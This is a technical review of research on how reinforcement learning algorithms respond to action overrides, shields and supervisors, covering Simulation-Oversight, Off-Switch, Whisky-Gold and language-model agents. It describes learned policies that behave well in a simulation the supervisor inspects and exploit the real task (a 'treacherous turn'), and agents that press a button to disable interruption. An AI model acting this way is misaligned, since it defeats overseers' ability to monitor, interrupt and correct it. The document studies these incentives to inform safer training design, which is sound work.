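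| Policy in Sim | Policy in Real | Return if it chooses Real | Return if it chooses Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Exploit | Complete | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 0.6 |

The best policy chooses Real, exploits the flaw there and completes the task properly in Sim. If it also exploited in Sim with probability e, its return would be

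0.9 × [3(1 − e) − 3e] + 0.1e = 2.7 − 5.3e

Exploiting in Sim gains 1 unit in the 10% of episodes that end there, but it replaces a reward of 3 with −3 in the other 90%, so the optimum is e = 0.

Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving. The search can find such a policy without a model of the supervisor, because policies that behave well in Sim collect more reward and are kept. In the previous section's terms, reward maximisation allows both an adversarial state incentive and an adversarial policy incentive.

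Proposition 1 describes the best policy but does not guarantee that a search will find it. A policy that chooses Sim and exploits everywhere returns 0.6. Changing only its choice from Sim to Real lowers the return to −2.6, and changing only its behaviour in Sim lowers it to 0.3. Changing both raises the return to 2.7.

Improving a policy in small steps can lead to the policy that empirical Sarsa learned, which has a return of 0.6, and get stuck there. This happens, for example, if the starting policy exploits in Real, never aborts voluntarily, chooses Real less than about 5% of the time, and exploits in Sim more than about 43% of the time.

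Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy, UH-CMA-ES, is a local search of this kind, and they warn that it can get stuck. It represents a policy with one softmax score for each state-action pair. The algorithm draws candidate policies from a normal distribution, runs them, and shifts the distribution towards those that performed best. They started with 100 evaluations per candidate, which was more stable than one. In Simulation-Oversight, all 100 training runs found the policy with a return of 2.7.

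The appendix task from the previous section has no optimal policy, because the return rises with the probability of action 3 but drops when that probability is exactly 1. In theory, a softmax policy never reaches exactly 1, so a search could keep improving. In standard double precision, however, the probability rounds to 1 once the score for action 3 is about 37 higher than the others, which would trigger the override.

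### How a policy gradient responds to an override

Policy gradient methods also adjust the policy directly, but they use the individual actions as well as the return. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in the policy's parameters θ raises the expected return J fastest.

The simplest such method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After an episode with return G, it changes the parameters in proportion to G ∇ log π(b | s) for each action b the agent selected in state s. The factor ∇ log π(b | s), called the score, is the direction that makes b more likely. A high return therefore raises the probability of the selected actions more than a low positive return does, and a negative return lowers it.

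On a MAMDP, REINFORCE could score either the proposed or the executed action. Start with the proposed action b, and suppose that the executed action a depends only on the state and b, apart from chance. Each step then contributes three factors to the probability of an episode:

π(b | s) × K(a | s, b) × P_S(s′ | s, a)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms that contain θ affect the gradient. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains for ordinary MDPs, the transition probabilities influence which episodes occur, but they drop out at this step. K drops out too, which leaves

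∇J = E[ G Σ_t ∇ log π(b_t | s_t) ]

The update is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average it points in the direction that raises the actual return, including the effect of overrides. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) and *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) prove versions of this result for particular safety filters. Both proofs assume that the filter does not depend on the policy's parameters.

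No Sarsa variant behaves this way. If a supervisor in Real blocks Exploit but allows Complete, empirical Sarsa keeps proposing Exploit, for the reasons given in the previous section. REINFORCE receives a return of −3 when it proposes Exploit and 2 when it proposes Complete, so it learns to propose Complete.

REINFORCE also doesn't need to differentiate the filter. Some other policy gradient methods compute how the return changes with the action and pass that gradient back to the policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that a non-differentiable filter blocks this gradient, and that a filter may map different unsafe proposals to the same executed action. In that case, REINFORCE can still learn that these proposals lead to a poor result, but not which of them would have been worst without the filter.

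### When the override depends on the rest of the policy

In Simulation-Oversight, the probability of a forced abort in Real is e, the policy's probability of exploiting in Sim. K therefore depends on θ, and the correct gradient has an extra term for each step, G ∇ log K(a | s, b), which ordinary REINFORCE omits. When the supervisor stops an agent that proposed Exploit in Real, this term is −3 ∇ log e, and including it would make exploiting in Sim less likely.

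For a policy that chooses Real and exploits there, a small increase in e has these effects on the return, per unit of e:

| Effect of exploiting more in Sim | Change in return | Included in the REINFORCE update? |
|---|---|---|
| More reward in Sim, in 10% of episodes | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | yes |
| More forced aborts in Real, in 90% of episodes | 0.9 × (−3 − 3) = −5.4 | no |

The return changes by −5.3, but the average update reflects only the gain of 0.1, so it moves e in the wrong direction. An episode that ends with a forced abort changes the probabilities in Choice and Real but not in Sim, which the agent didn't visit in that episode.

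A REINFORCE agent that has separate parameters for each state, scores its proposals and learns in small steps should therefore learn to exploit in Sim. Once e exceeds 3/7, Sim is worth more than Real even to an agent that exploits in Real, so the agent should start choosing Sim. Its return should approach 0.6, as with empirical Sarsa. Its behaviour in Real may take a very long time to settle, because the supervisor soon stops it almost every time, whatever it proposes. Langlois and Everitt did not report training REINFORCE in this environment, so these predictions are untested.

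Sharing a neural network's parameters between Sim and Real does not restore the missing term. In the extreme case, the policy always chooses Real, exploits with the same probability e in both places, and otherwise completes the task. At e = 0.5, the derivative of the return with respect to e is −4.4, while the REINFORCE estimate is 0.55. The derivative and the estimate have opposite signs at every value of e.

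REINFORCE in effect treats the supervisor's current behaviour as fixed. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* describes how repeated retraining treats the environment the same way. Both methods can therefore settle on a policy that is stable but not optimal.

*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a comparable gap can occur in text generation. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. In the paper's setting, it first fills the positions where it is most confident, so its probabilities determine both the words and their order of writing. A gradient that includes only the choice of words omits the effect on the order. In an example with two positions, this gradient is zero in a direction that would raise the reward.

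### What goes wrong when the executed action is scored

A program could instead record the executed action, as Q-learning does on a MAMDP, and compute its score under the agent's own policy π. But the environment drew that action from the empirical policy π̇. For a single decision, the average update is then

Σ_a [π̇(a | s) / π(a | s)] × G(a) × ∇π(a | s)

where G(a) is the average return after the environment executes a. The ratio in front distorts the estimate unless the two policies agree.

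Take the toy car at the edge of its lane, with steering that jams 20% of the time and makes the car hold its course. To keep the sums short, let the episode end after one decision. Let q be the probability that the car proposes to correct. With rewards of 0 for correcting and −10 for holding, the expected return is −10(1 − 0.8q), so it rises at a rate of 8 as q increases. At q = 0.9, the two versions of REINFORCE give these estimates of that rate:

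| Reward for correcting | Reward for holding | True rate | Scoring the proposed action | Scoring the executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 8 | −12 |

The second row adds 20 to both rewards, which cannot change the best policy. But scoring the executed action now makes the car less likely to correct. Whenever the steering jams, the car holds its course and receives a reward of 10, so the update makes holding more likely even if the car proposed correcting. The car would settle at q = 0.75, although the best policy is always to correct.

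Subtracting a constant from the return has the same effect as shifting the rewards. Programs routinely subtract one, called a baseline, to make the updates less noisy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a baseline does not bias the gradient, because the policy is a probability distribution. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average score of an action drawn from π is zero. If the actions are drawn from π̇ instead, the average is generally not zero, so the choice of baseline can change what the agent learns.

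One way to remove the bias is to score the executed action under the empirical policy, with ∇ log π̇(a | s). This gives the correct gradient of the actual return even if P_A depends on the whole policy, but P_A must be known and differentiable. Invalid action masking satisfies both conditions, and Huang and Ontañón prove that scoring actions under the masked policy gives a valid policy gradient. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) compares this with a "naive" version that draws actions from the masked policy but scores them under the unmasked one. The naive version can do as well in simple tasks, but it did worse in a full strategy game.

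*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) applies the same idea to robots whose commands have an upper and a lower limit. The usual estimator uses the probability of the proposed command, even if the program then cuts that command back to the limit, and it is unbiased. The paper's estimator instead uses the total probability of all commands beyond that limit. It is also unbiased and has lower variance. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends it to a larger family of transformations.

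Another correction, multiplying each update by π(a | s)/π̇(a | s), cancels the distorting ratio and produces an agent that ignores the override. In the car example, both rows then give a rate of 10, the correct value for steering that never jams. This policy gradient would optimise the underlying MDP, as Q-learning does. It also needs coverage, because no weight can make up for an action that never occurs. In longer episodes, the program has to multiply the ratios from all the steps, which can make the estimates extremely noisy.

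### The inverting bandit

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE in only one environment, the Exp Inverting Bandit. This is the one-step task from earlier sections, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in which the environment favours actions that the policy makes unlikely:

P_A(a | π, s) = exp(−3π(a | s)) / Σ_a′ exp(−3π(a′ | s))

They trained each algorithm 100 times and reported the average probabilities of the final policies:

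| Algorithm | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| UH-CMA-ES | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The three value-based methods correctly learn that action 1 is worth the most when executed, so they always propose it, and the environment therefore rarely executes it. Empirical Sarsa does no better than the others because a one-step episode has no next action whose value could reflect the override.

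UH-CMA-ES comes close to the highest possible expected reward, about 0.58. By symmetry, the lowest possible is about −0.58, so the average REINFORCE policy is close to the worst possible.

Langlois and Everitt state that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from all the other algorithms they analyse, but leave a precise characterisation to future work. The paper doesn't specify which action their REINFORCE agent scores or whether it uses a baseline. The instructions Langlois published with the code cover the three other environments, but not the bandit or REINFORCE.

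The average updates of three simple versions, starting from equal probabilities, lead to different results:

- If the agent scores a proposal that it draws separately from its policy, the reward is independent of that proposal. The average update is zero, which gives no reason for action 3 to disappear.
- If the agent scores the executed action without a baseline, it ends up always proposing action 1, for an expected reward of −0.46.
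- If it scores the executed action and subtracts the average reward as a baseline, it ends up with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.33 and 0, for an expected reward of about −0.58.

The version with the baseline finds the worst possible policy because it raises the probability of actions that did better than average, and raising an action's probability in this bandit makes the environment execute it less often. Like the reported policy, this one mixes actions 1 and 2 and avoids action 3, but its probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, while the reported ones are 0.51 and 0.49. None of these calculations explains the reported result. The reported probabilities are also averages, so individual runs may have ended with quite different policies.

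### Language-model agents

Developers now use policy gradients to train language models that search the web or call other tools. The model's actions are tokens, the short pieces of text it generates, and the record of an episode mixes them with text from the tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this training, warns that the update must cover only the tokens the model produced. *Selective Rollout* (2026) applies the same rule and reports that without it, unexpected text from the environment causes large spikes in the size of the gradient.

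These works deal with ordinary tool output, but the rule also applies to overrides. If a filter replaces a tool call before execution, the model's original call is the proposed action and the replacement comes from the environment. The program has to keep the original call to score it. If it stores only the replacement and excludes it from the update, the proposals that triggered the filter get no training signal. If it treats the replacement as the model's own text, the update has the same bias as in the car example.

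Some training methods also use a ratio of two probabilities for each token. *CARM* (2026), which leaves some sampled responses out of the update, divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated the response. This accounts for changes in the model since it generated the response. To account for a filter that inserted the token, the denominator would have to be the token's probability under the empirical policy, which includes the filter. Even the right denominator would not fully remove the filter's effect, because such methods usually clip the ratio to keep training stable.

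None of these papers includes an overseer whose decision depends on what the model would do in another situation. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test Langlois and Everitt's classification on language-model agents. If a developer blocked an agent's real tool calls because the agent had misbehaved in a simulation, the usual update would omit the same term that it omits in Simulation-Oversight.

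## What did trained agents do?

Langlois and Everitt trained Q-learning, virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy UH-CMA-ES on Simulation-Oversight and two small gridworlds. They had predicted from each algorithm's objective which ways of evading an override it could learn, and the experiments tested these predictions.

### Two ways to evade an override

An adversarial state incentive leads an agent towards states where overrides do it less harm. An adversarial policy incentive leads it to change its current action, or its policy, to avoid triggering the override. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions by producing adversarial examples (inputs that fool a neural network).

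An influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, can show which incentives an objective allows. The action selection function P_A is one of the variables, and there is a response incentive if a different P_A would lead to a different learned policy. This requires two paths of arrows from P_A to the same reward, a control path that goes through the agent's policy and an information path that does not. Responding to P_A can increase reward because the policy helps to control the variable where the two paths meet.

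The type of incentive depends on whether the control path passes through a state before or at that meeting point:

| Control path | Information path | Where they meet | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_A → policy → current action → current reward | P_A → current action → current reward | current action | adversarial policy incentive |
| P_A → policy → current action → next state → next action → next reward | P_A → next action → next reward | next action, after a state | adversarial state incentive |

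Suppose a safety driver blocks sharp turns. The car can avoid the override by proposing a gentler turn, so the paths meet at the current action. If the driver instead intervenes only on narrow roads, the car can avoid the override by turning onto a wide one, and the control path goes through the car's next position.

The objectives differ in where P_A enters the diagram:

| Objective | Algorithm | Actions that P_A affects directly | State incentive possible? | Policy incentive possible? |
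|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | UH-CMA-ES | all | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | none | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | virtual Sarsa | none | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | empirical Sarsa | all after the current one | yes | no |

For Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, the diagram shows the underlying MDP, so it has no information path. A "yes" means only that the objective allows the incentive. Whether an agent learns to evade overrides also depends on the environment.

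*Discovering Agents*, which Everitt co-authored, later criticised the original diagram because its arrow from the modification to the policy could suggest that the agent sees the result of an override before it acts. The newer paper turns the policy into a "mechanism", a variable that specifies how another variable depends on its causes. An arrow between two mechanisms then shows that the policy adapts to the override rule. The redrawn diagram assumes an agent that maximises its expected return, so it fits UH-CMA-ES better than Q-learning, which doesn't adapt to the rule.

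*Discovering Agents* also questions the reliability of incentive analysis with such graphs, and lists Langlois and Everitt's paper as one application of that analysis. In its main example, the same diagram fits two recommender systems with different incentives. It concludes that the analysis is trustworthy only if no arrows lead into mechanisms other than the agent's own decision rules. A supervisor who inspects the policy seems to violate this condition, because changing the policy then changes how proposals turn into executed actions. However, the predictions for the experiments don't depend on the diagrams, because Langlois and Everitt's propositions characterise the objectives without using them.

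### Results in Simulation-Oversight

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps. They then removed the exploration noise and looked at the final policies. All 100 runs of an algorithm had learned the same policy, which gave one action in each state a probability above 99%. The last column gives the expected return with the supervisor in place:

| Algorithm | Choice | Sim | Real | Return |
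|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do nothing to avoid the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa avoids Real, the only state with overrides, as the adversarial state incentive predicts, but it still proposes Exploit when it lands there by chance. UH-CMA-ES uses its behaviour in Sim to change what the supervisor sees in its policy and still enters Real, which reflects the adversarial policy incentive.

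The three value-based algorithms happen to start with the behaviour the supervisor wants because of how the program breaks ties. Every state has the same three actions, and the first one means Real in Choice and Complete elsewhere. When several actions have equal values, the program picks the first, so the agents initially go to Real and complete the task, for a return of 1.8.

If the table starts at 0, a single exploratory Exploit in Sim changes the agent's policy. Exploit brings a reward of 1, while Complete brings 0, so the agent switches to Exploit and the supervisor begins to stop it in Real. With ε = 0.1, the switch takes about 240 episodes on average, in a run of roughly 5 million. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa then earn much less than they did at the start and never return to the earlier policy. UH-CMA-ES finds the best policy but needs orders of magnitude more training data.

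The discount factor of 1 falls outside the convergence theorems, but this makes no practical difference in such short episodes.

### The off switch and the whisky

The two gridworlds come from the suite of small safety tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent moves from cell to cell, loses 1 unit of reward per step and receives 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. Each environment also has a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures how well the agent does what the designers want.

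In Off-Switch, the agent has to go through a narrow corridor with an interruption cell to reach the goal. When it enters this cell, it has a 50% chance of being stuck there for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by first taking a detour to step on a button. The performance score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the detour lowers it.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which reused the suite, lists the direct route as 8 steps and the route over the button as 12. Without discounting, the button route returns 38. The direct route returns 42 if nothing happens and −100 after an interruption, for an average of −29. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore has a strong reason to press the button, while an agent that ignores them would take the direct route to save 4 steps.

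In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path to the gold. Drinking it brings 5 extra units of reward, but afterwards the agent acts at random most of the time. The best policy is to avoid the bottle by taking a slightly longer path. In this environment, the performance score is the same as the reward.

Langlois and Everitt changed both tasks. In Off-Switch, they added the cell for interrupted agents described earlier. They reduced the whisky grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2 to make learning easier. Random moves do less harm on a smaller grid, so they biased the random moves away from the goal, with probabilities of 40% each for down and left and 10% each for up and right. After drinking, an agent that always proposes to move right moves right only 19% of the time and left 36%. They also replaced the original program's view of the whole grid with a single number that encodes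 the agent's position and the state of the button or bottle.

They classified each trained policy by whether it was more likely to turn towards the button or the whisky at the first opportunity:

| Behaviour | Q-learning | Virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa | UH-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns towards the button | no | no | yes | yes |
| Turns towards the whisky | yes | yes | no | no |

The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, and only those that disable the switch avoid the whisky. Both the interruption and the drunkenness are action modifications in these experiments, so an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other. Q-learning values the whisky at 5 units with no penalty, because it computes its values after drinking as if it could walk straight to the gold.

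The gridworlds cannot distinguish empirical Sarsa from UH-CMA-ES, because only the adversarial state incentive matters there and both algorithms have it. The agent avoids the interruption or the random moves by changing the state of the button or by staying away from the bottle, and proposing a different action would not make an override less likely. The two algorithms differ in Simulation-Oversight and in the inverting bandit.

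Off-Switch also violates the coverage condition. An agent that hasn't pressed the button can never act freely in the added cell, so it never learns what most actions there would do. This is harmless for Q-learning unless the table starts with very high values. The agent gets through the interruption cell half the time, so it learns the value of moving on towards the goal, and Q-learning's updates use that value because it is the highest.

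### How reliable are these results?

The details of the gridworld experiments are inconsistent. The caption of the results table gives 100 million training steps, but the appendix gives 10 million. The appendix and Langlois's instructions for reproducing the results both use 10 runs per algorithm, but the plots show 15. In the instructions, a comment gives the whisky's state as number 11, but the command for plotting how often agents drink the whisky selects number 9.

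The results for virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch are also less clear than they appear in the table. According to the appendix, all 10 runs of each algorithm ended with the same behaviour. But in the plot of 15 runs, virtual Sarsa's probability of disabling the switch rises at the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate of 0.1 and report that individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies.

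This explanation is plausible. Virtual Sarsa randomly samples the next action in its target, and with a fixed learning rate the resulting noise never averages out. The two routes differ by only 4 units when nobody interrupts, so modest errors can reverse the agent's preference. Q-learning doesn't sample the next action in its target, so it avoids this noise. The "no" for virtual Sarsa may therefore depend on when training stopped, and a run with a shrinking learning rate would test the theory better.

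Langlois and Everitt tried few other settings, and they chose the exploration rate, the fixed learning rate and three parameters of UH-CMA-ES without testing alternatives. The tasks are also tiny. Simulation-Oversight has three states in which the agent acts, and the whisky grid has eight cells. The learned policies can therefore be compared with exact calculations, but the experiments don't show how function approximation would affect them.

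### On-policy and off-policy learning

Leike and colleagues trained deep networks on the original gridworlds using A2C, an on-policy policy gradient method, and Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning that is off-policy in the form they used. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C in particular was unstable.

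A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow ignored the interruptions. The whisky experiment did not include A2C, because drinking raises the exploration rate of an ε-greedy agent and A2C has no such rate. It compared Rainbow with a version that used the Sarsa update. The original Rainbow drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version avoided it.

Leike and colleagues attributed this pattern to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. They argued that an off-policy algorithm learns the best policy assuming it will be able to follow it, whatever policy produced the data, while an on-policy algorithm adapts to the deficiencies of its own behaviour. This would explain the results in both gridworlds, but they also noted that a simple modification can sometimes make an on-policy algorithm safely interruptible.

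Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it responds to overrides. In an ordinary MDP, Virtual Sarsa is the same as Sarsa, the standard example of an on-policy algorithm. Yet in Simulation-Oversight it learned the same policy as Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, in all 100 runs. Empirical Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES, which are also on-policy, learned policies that differed from this one and from each other.

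Virtual Sarsa can reasonably be called off-policy once somebody overrides it, because the empirical policy then produces the data while the algorithm evaluates the virtual policy. But classifying a Sarsa agent this way requires knowing whether its update uses the proposed or the executed next action, which is the distinction that Langlois and Everitt draw.

The 2017 experiments already contained evidence that being off-policy is not enough to make an agent ignore an override. Rainbow is off-policy whether it updates the value of the executed action (up) or the proposed action (left), but it ignored interruptions only when it updated the value of the executed action. Leike and colleagues had to change their program to make it do so.

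They also had to switch off one of Rainbow's usual features, multi-step returns. With these, the target adds up the rewards of several steps before it uses an estimate. For three steps, it is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max_a Q(s₃, a)

In a three-step return, the second and third rewards depend on the actions the environment executed after the first step, including forced or random ones. With these returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Theorem 6 covers only the one-step target, so a deep Q-learning agent with multi-step returns may respond to overrides even if it records the executed actions correctly.

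The type of interruption matters too. In an informal experiment, Richard Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that also updates the values of earlier steps, to balance a pole on a cart. In the interrupted condition, the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Both algorithms then spent their time further to the left:

| Algorithm | Average position without interruptions | Average position with interruptions |
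|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning | −0.07 | −0.16 |

To make the comparison fair, Möhn excluded everything that happened in the uninterrupted condition after the cart crossed the line. Möhn considered the results inconclusive and asked, among other things, whether the histograms of the cart's position were stable enough to support conclusions. A shift for Q-learning would not contradict the theory, because the interruption ended the episode without replacing an action. That made it an ordinary transition, which Q-learning takes into account.

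### Language models in the same gridworlds

No later study appears to have repeated Langlois and Everitt's comparison of the four algorithms with deep networks. Two studies from 2026 tested language models in versions of Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold, but neither compared learning rules.

Gallego's agents use a language model whose weights never change. The model writes a plan, receives the results, and revises a set of written instructions for the next round. Each condition had three runs, each with three rounds of three episodes. In one condition, the model received only the rewards. In another, it also received a warning whenever it did something unsafe, such as stepping on the button.

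With rewards alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pressed the button and avoided the whisky, like empirical Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES. With instructions it could not revise, the same model pressed the button and drank the whisky, so only its avoidance of the whisky came from experience. Gemini 3 Flash also learned to avoid the whisky from rewards alone, but it did not press the button in the final round of any run. With the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided both the button and the whisky.

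Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the grid and a list of possible moves, without explaining the goal or the rewards. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps. These were the average scores in Off-Switch:

| Model | Reward | Hidden performance score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
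| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao read the last model's reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. It walked into the cell on purpose and, after the interruption, concluded that it had picked the item up. Judged by its results alone, the model looks almost perfectly indifferent to interruptions. An agent that always took the direct route would have a performance score of 42 and an average reward of about −4.

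Çağatan and Zhao describe Whisky-Gold as nearly solved, with average rewards between 43.8 and 47.9, but by Gallego's count the route around the whisky earns only 44. If the grids are the same, GPT-5-mini's average of 47.9 means that it drank the whisky in at least some episodes and still reached the gold quickly, so a high reward in this version doesn't show that a model avoided the whisky.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models with reinforcement learning, but on four other gridworlds, none of which involves an override.

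## Should the learner record the proposed action or the executed one?

After an override, a learner can store the reward under either the proposed action or the executed one. Langlois and Everitt's versions of Q-learning and Sarsa use the executed action. If the learner uses the proposed action instead, the same Q-learning rule produces an agent that takes overrides into account.

Suppose a delivery robot has to get to the other side of a road. Crossing pays 10, a detour over a bridge pays 4 and stopping pays 0, and each of them ends the episode. A safety system replaces crossing with stopping 80% of the time. The robot proposes to cross in five episodes and gets through once. It also tries the detour. With a learning rate of 1/N, it learns the following:

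| Action stored | Rewards entered for crossing | Value of crossing | Value of the detour | Final choice | Average reward with the override | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 10 | 10 | 4 | cross | 2 | 10 |
| Proposed | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | detour | 4 | 4 |

If the program stores executed actions, it records the four zeros under stopping. Both values of crossing are correct, because the robot gets 10 for crossing and an average of 2 for proposing to cross. If the program stores proposals instead, the robot earns 2 more per episode while the safety system is in place and 6 less once it is removed.

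A robot that stores executed actions learns to propose crossing no matter how often the system stops it, as long as it sometimes gets across. If it stores proposed actions instead, it learns to propose crossing only when the system stops it less than 60% of the time, because the average reward for that proposal is then above 4.

When the override depends only on the state and the proposed action, a learner that records proposals is learning in an ordinary MDP whose transitions include the override. Q-learning then converges to the best policy with the override in place. Coverage is also easier to ensure, because the agent can propose any action at any time. An action that the overseer always blocks still gets a correct value, which is the value of its replacement.

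Simulation-Oversight doesn't fit this description, because its supervisor responds to the policy's behaviour in Sim. A Q-learning agent that recorded its proposed actions in this environment would still learn to exploit in Sim, so the supervisor would stop it on most visits to Real. With ε = 0.1, choosing Sim would be worth about 0.64 and choosing Real about −2.24, so the agent would learn the same policy as empirical Sarsa.

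If the supervisor blocks Exploit in Real and allows Complete, Q-learning with stored proposals would learn to propose Complete, but empirical Sarsa would not.

Sarsa needs two such decisions, one for the entry it updates and one for the next action in its target. Add an earlier step to the example, in which the robot walks to the kerb for a reward of 0, and let γ be 1. For a robot that always proposes to cross at the kerb, the four combinations give these values for walking there:

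| Entry updated | Next action in the target | Value of walking to the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | proposed (virtual Sarsa) | 10 |
| Executed | executed (empirical Sarsa) | 2 |
| Proposed | proposed | 2 |
| Proposed | executed | 0.4 |

The last combination is an easy programming mistake. It counts the override twice, because the entry for crossing already includes the failed attempts and the target then uses that entry only 20% of the time.

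The software interface often determines which action the learner records. Many reinforcement learning programs use the Gymnasium interface, in which the environment returns an observation and a reward after each step but not the action it executed. If a safety system inside the environment replaces actions, a standard learning algorithm records the proposed action by default. A designer who wants the executed action has to make the environment return it.

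### How a shield changes an action

Most of the evidence on this choice comes from work on shielding, in which a safety module checks actions and keeps the agent from executing unsafe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three mechanisms:

- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which can be a fixed fallback or a random choice among the safe actions.
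- Projection swaps it for the safe action closest to the proposal.
- Masking restricts the agent's choice to safe actions in advance.

Suppose a car can steer anywhere between −1 and 1, and only values between −0.2 and 0.2 are safe at the moment. The mechanisms treat two proposals as follows:

| Mechanism | Proposal of 0.5 | Proposal of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a fallback | 0 | 0.1 |
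| Replacement by random choice | anything from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Projection | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The last row shows Krasowski and colleagues' own method for continuous actions. It shrinks the whole steering range to fit the safe range and requires both ranges to have the same centre.

The mechanisms also change how often the car executes each safe action. If it spreads its proposals evenly between −1 and 1, 80% of them are unsafe. Projection turns half of these into −0.2 and half into 0.2, so the car spends most of its time at the two ends of the safe range. A fallback makes it drive straight 80% of the time, while random replacement spreads its steering evenly over the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues note that the executed actions after replacement or projection no longer follow the policy's distribution, which can be a problem for on-policy algorithms.

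*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that adds shields to Gymnasium environments. The library uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action in advance. A pre-shield then gives the learning algorithm a mask that allows only actions whose risk is below a threshold, or the least risky actions if none qualify. A post-shield replaces the agent's proposed action if its risk is too high. The user picks the replacement rule, such as braking, taking the safest action, or taking the safe action with the highest learned value.

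With a pre-shield, the agent's choice and the executed action are the same, so the learner doesn't have to choose which to store. But the algorithm must be able to use a mask, and the shield must check every action in a state, whereas a post-shield needs to find only one safe replacement.

### Four ways to store the result

For a shield that changes actions after the agent has proposed them, Krasowski and colleagues list four kinds of record. The reward and the next state always come from the executed action. The last column gives the value of crossing for the delivery robot, with a penalty of 1 for each override where the record includes one:

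| Name | Action stored | Reward stored | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | as received | 2 |
| Adaption penalty | proposed | minus a penalty after an override | 1.2 |
| Safe action | executed | as received | 10 |
| Both | after an override, one record for each action | with the penalty in the proposal's record | 1.2 |

In a table of values, storing both actions has the same effect on the estimate for crossing as storing the proposal with a penalty. The extra record improves only the estimate for stopping. Goodall and Belardinelli's algorithm, described earlier, is a variant of this approach that moves the value of the rejected action towards 0.

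A penalty for overrides works only if the program stores it under the proposed action, as the earlier forced-abort example showed. Even then, it changes the task. If the safety system stopped the robot half the time, proposing to cross would earn 5 on average, compared with 4 for the detour. A penalty of 3 per override would lower the value of proposing to cross to 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so the robot would take the detour. There would be fewer overrides, but the robot would earn 1 unit less reward per episode than it could by proposing to cross, even with the override still in place.

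Krasowski and colleagues expect the naive record, which stores the proposed action, to suit on-policy algorithms because that action comes from the current policy. They recommend considering the executed action for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy selected. The stored reward then belongs to the transition that actually happened. For masking with a finite list of actions, the two records are the same. For masking by rescaling, storing the executed action is inconsistent with how later proposals are treated. If rescaling reduces a car's proposed steering from 0.5 to 0.1, the car would learn that 0.1 is good, but when it next proposed 0.1, rescaling would reduce that to 0.02.

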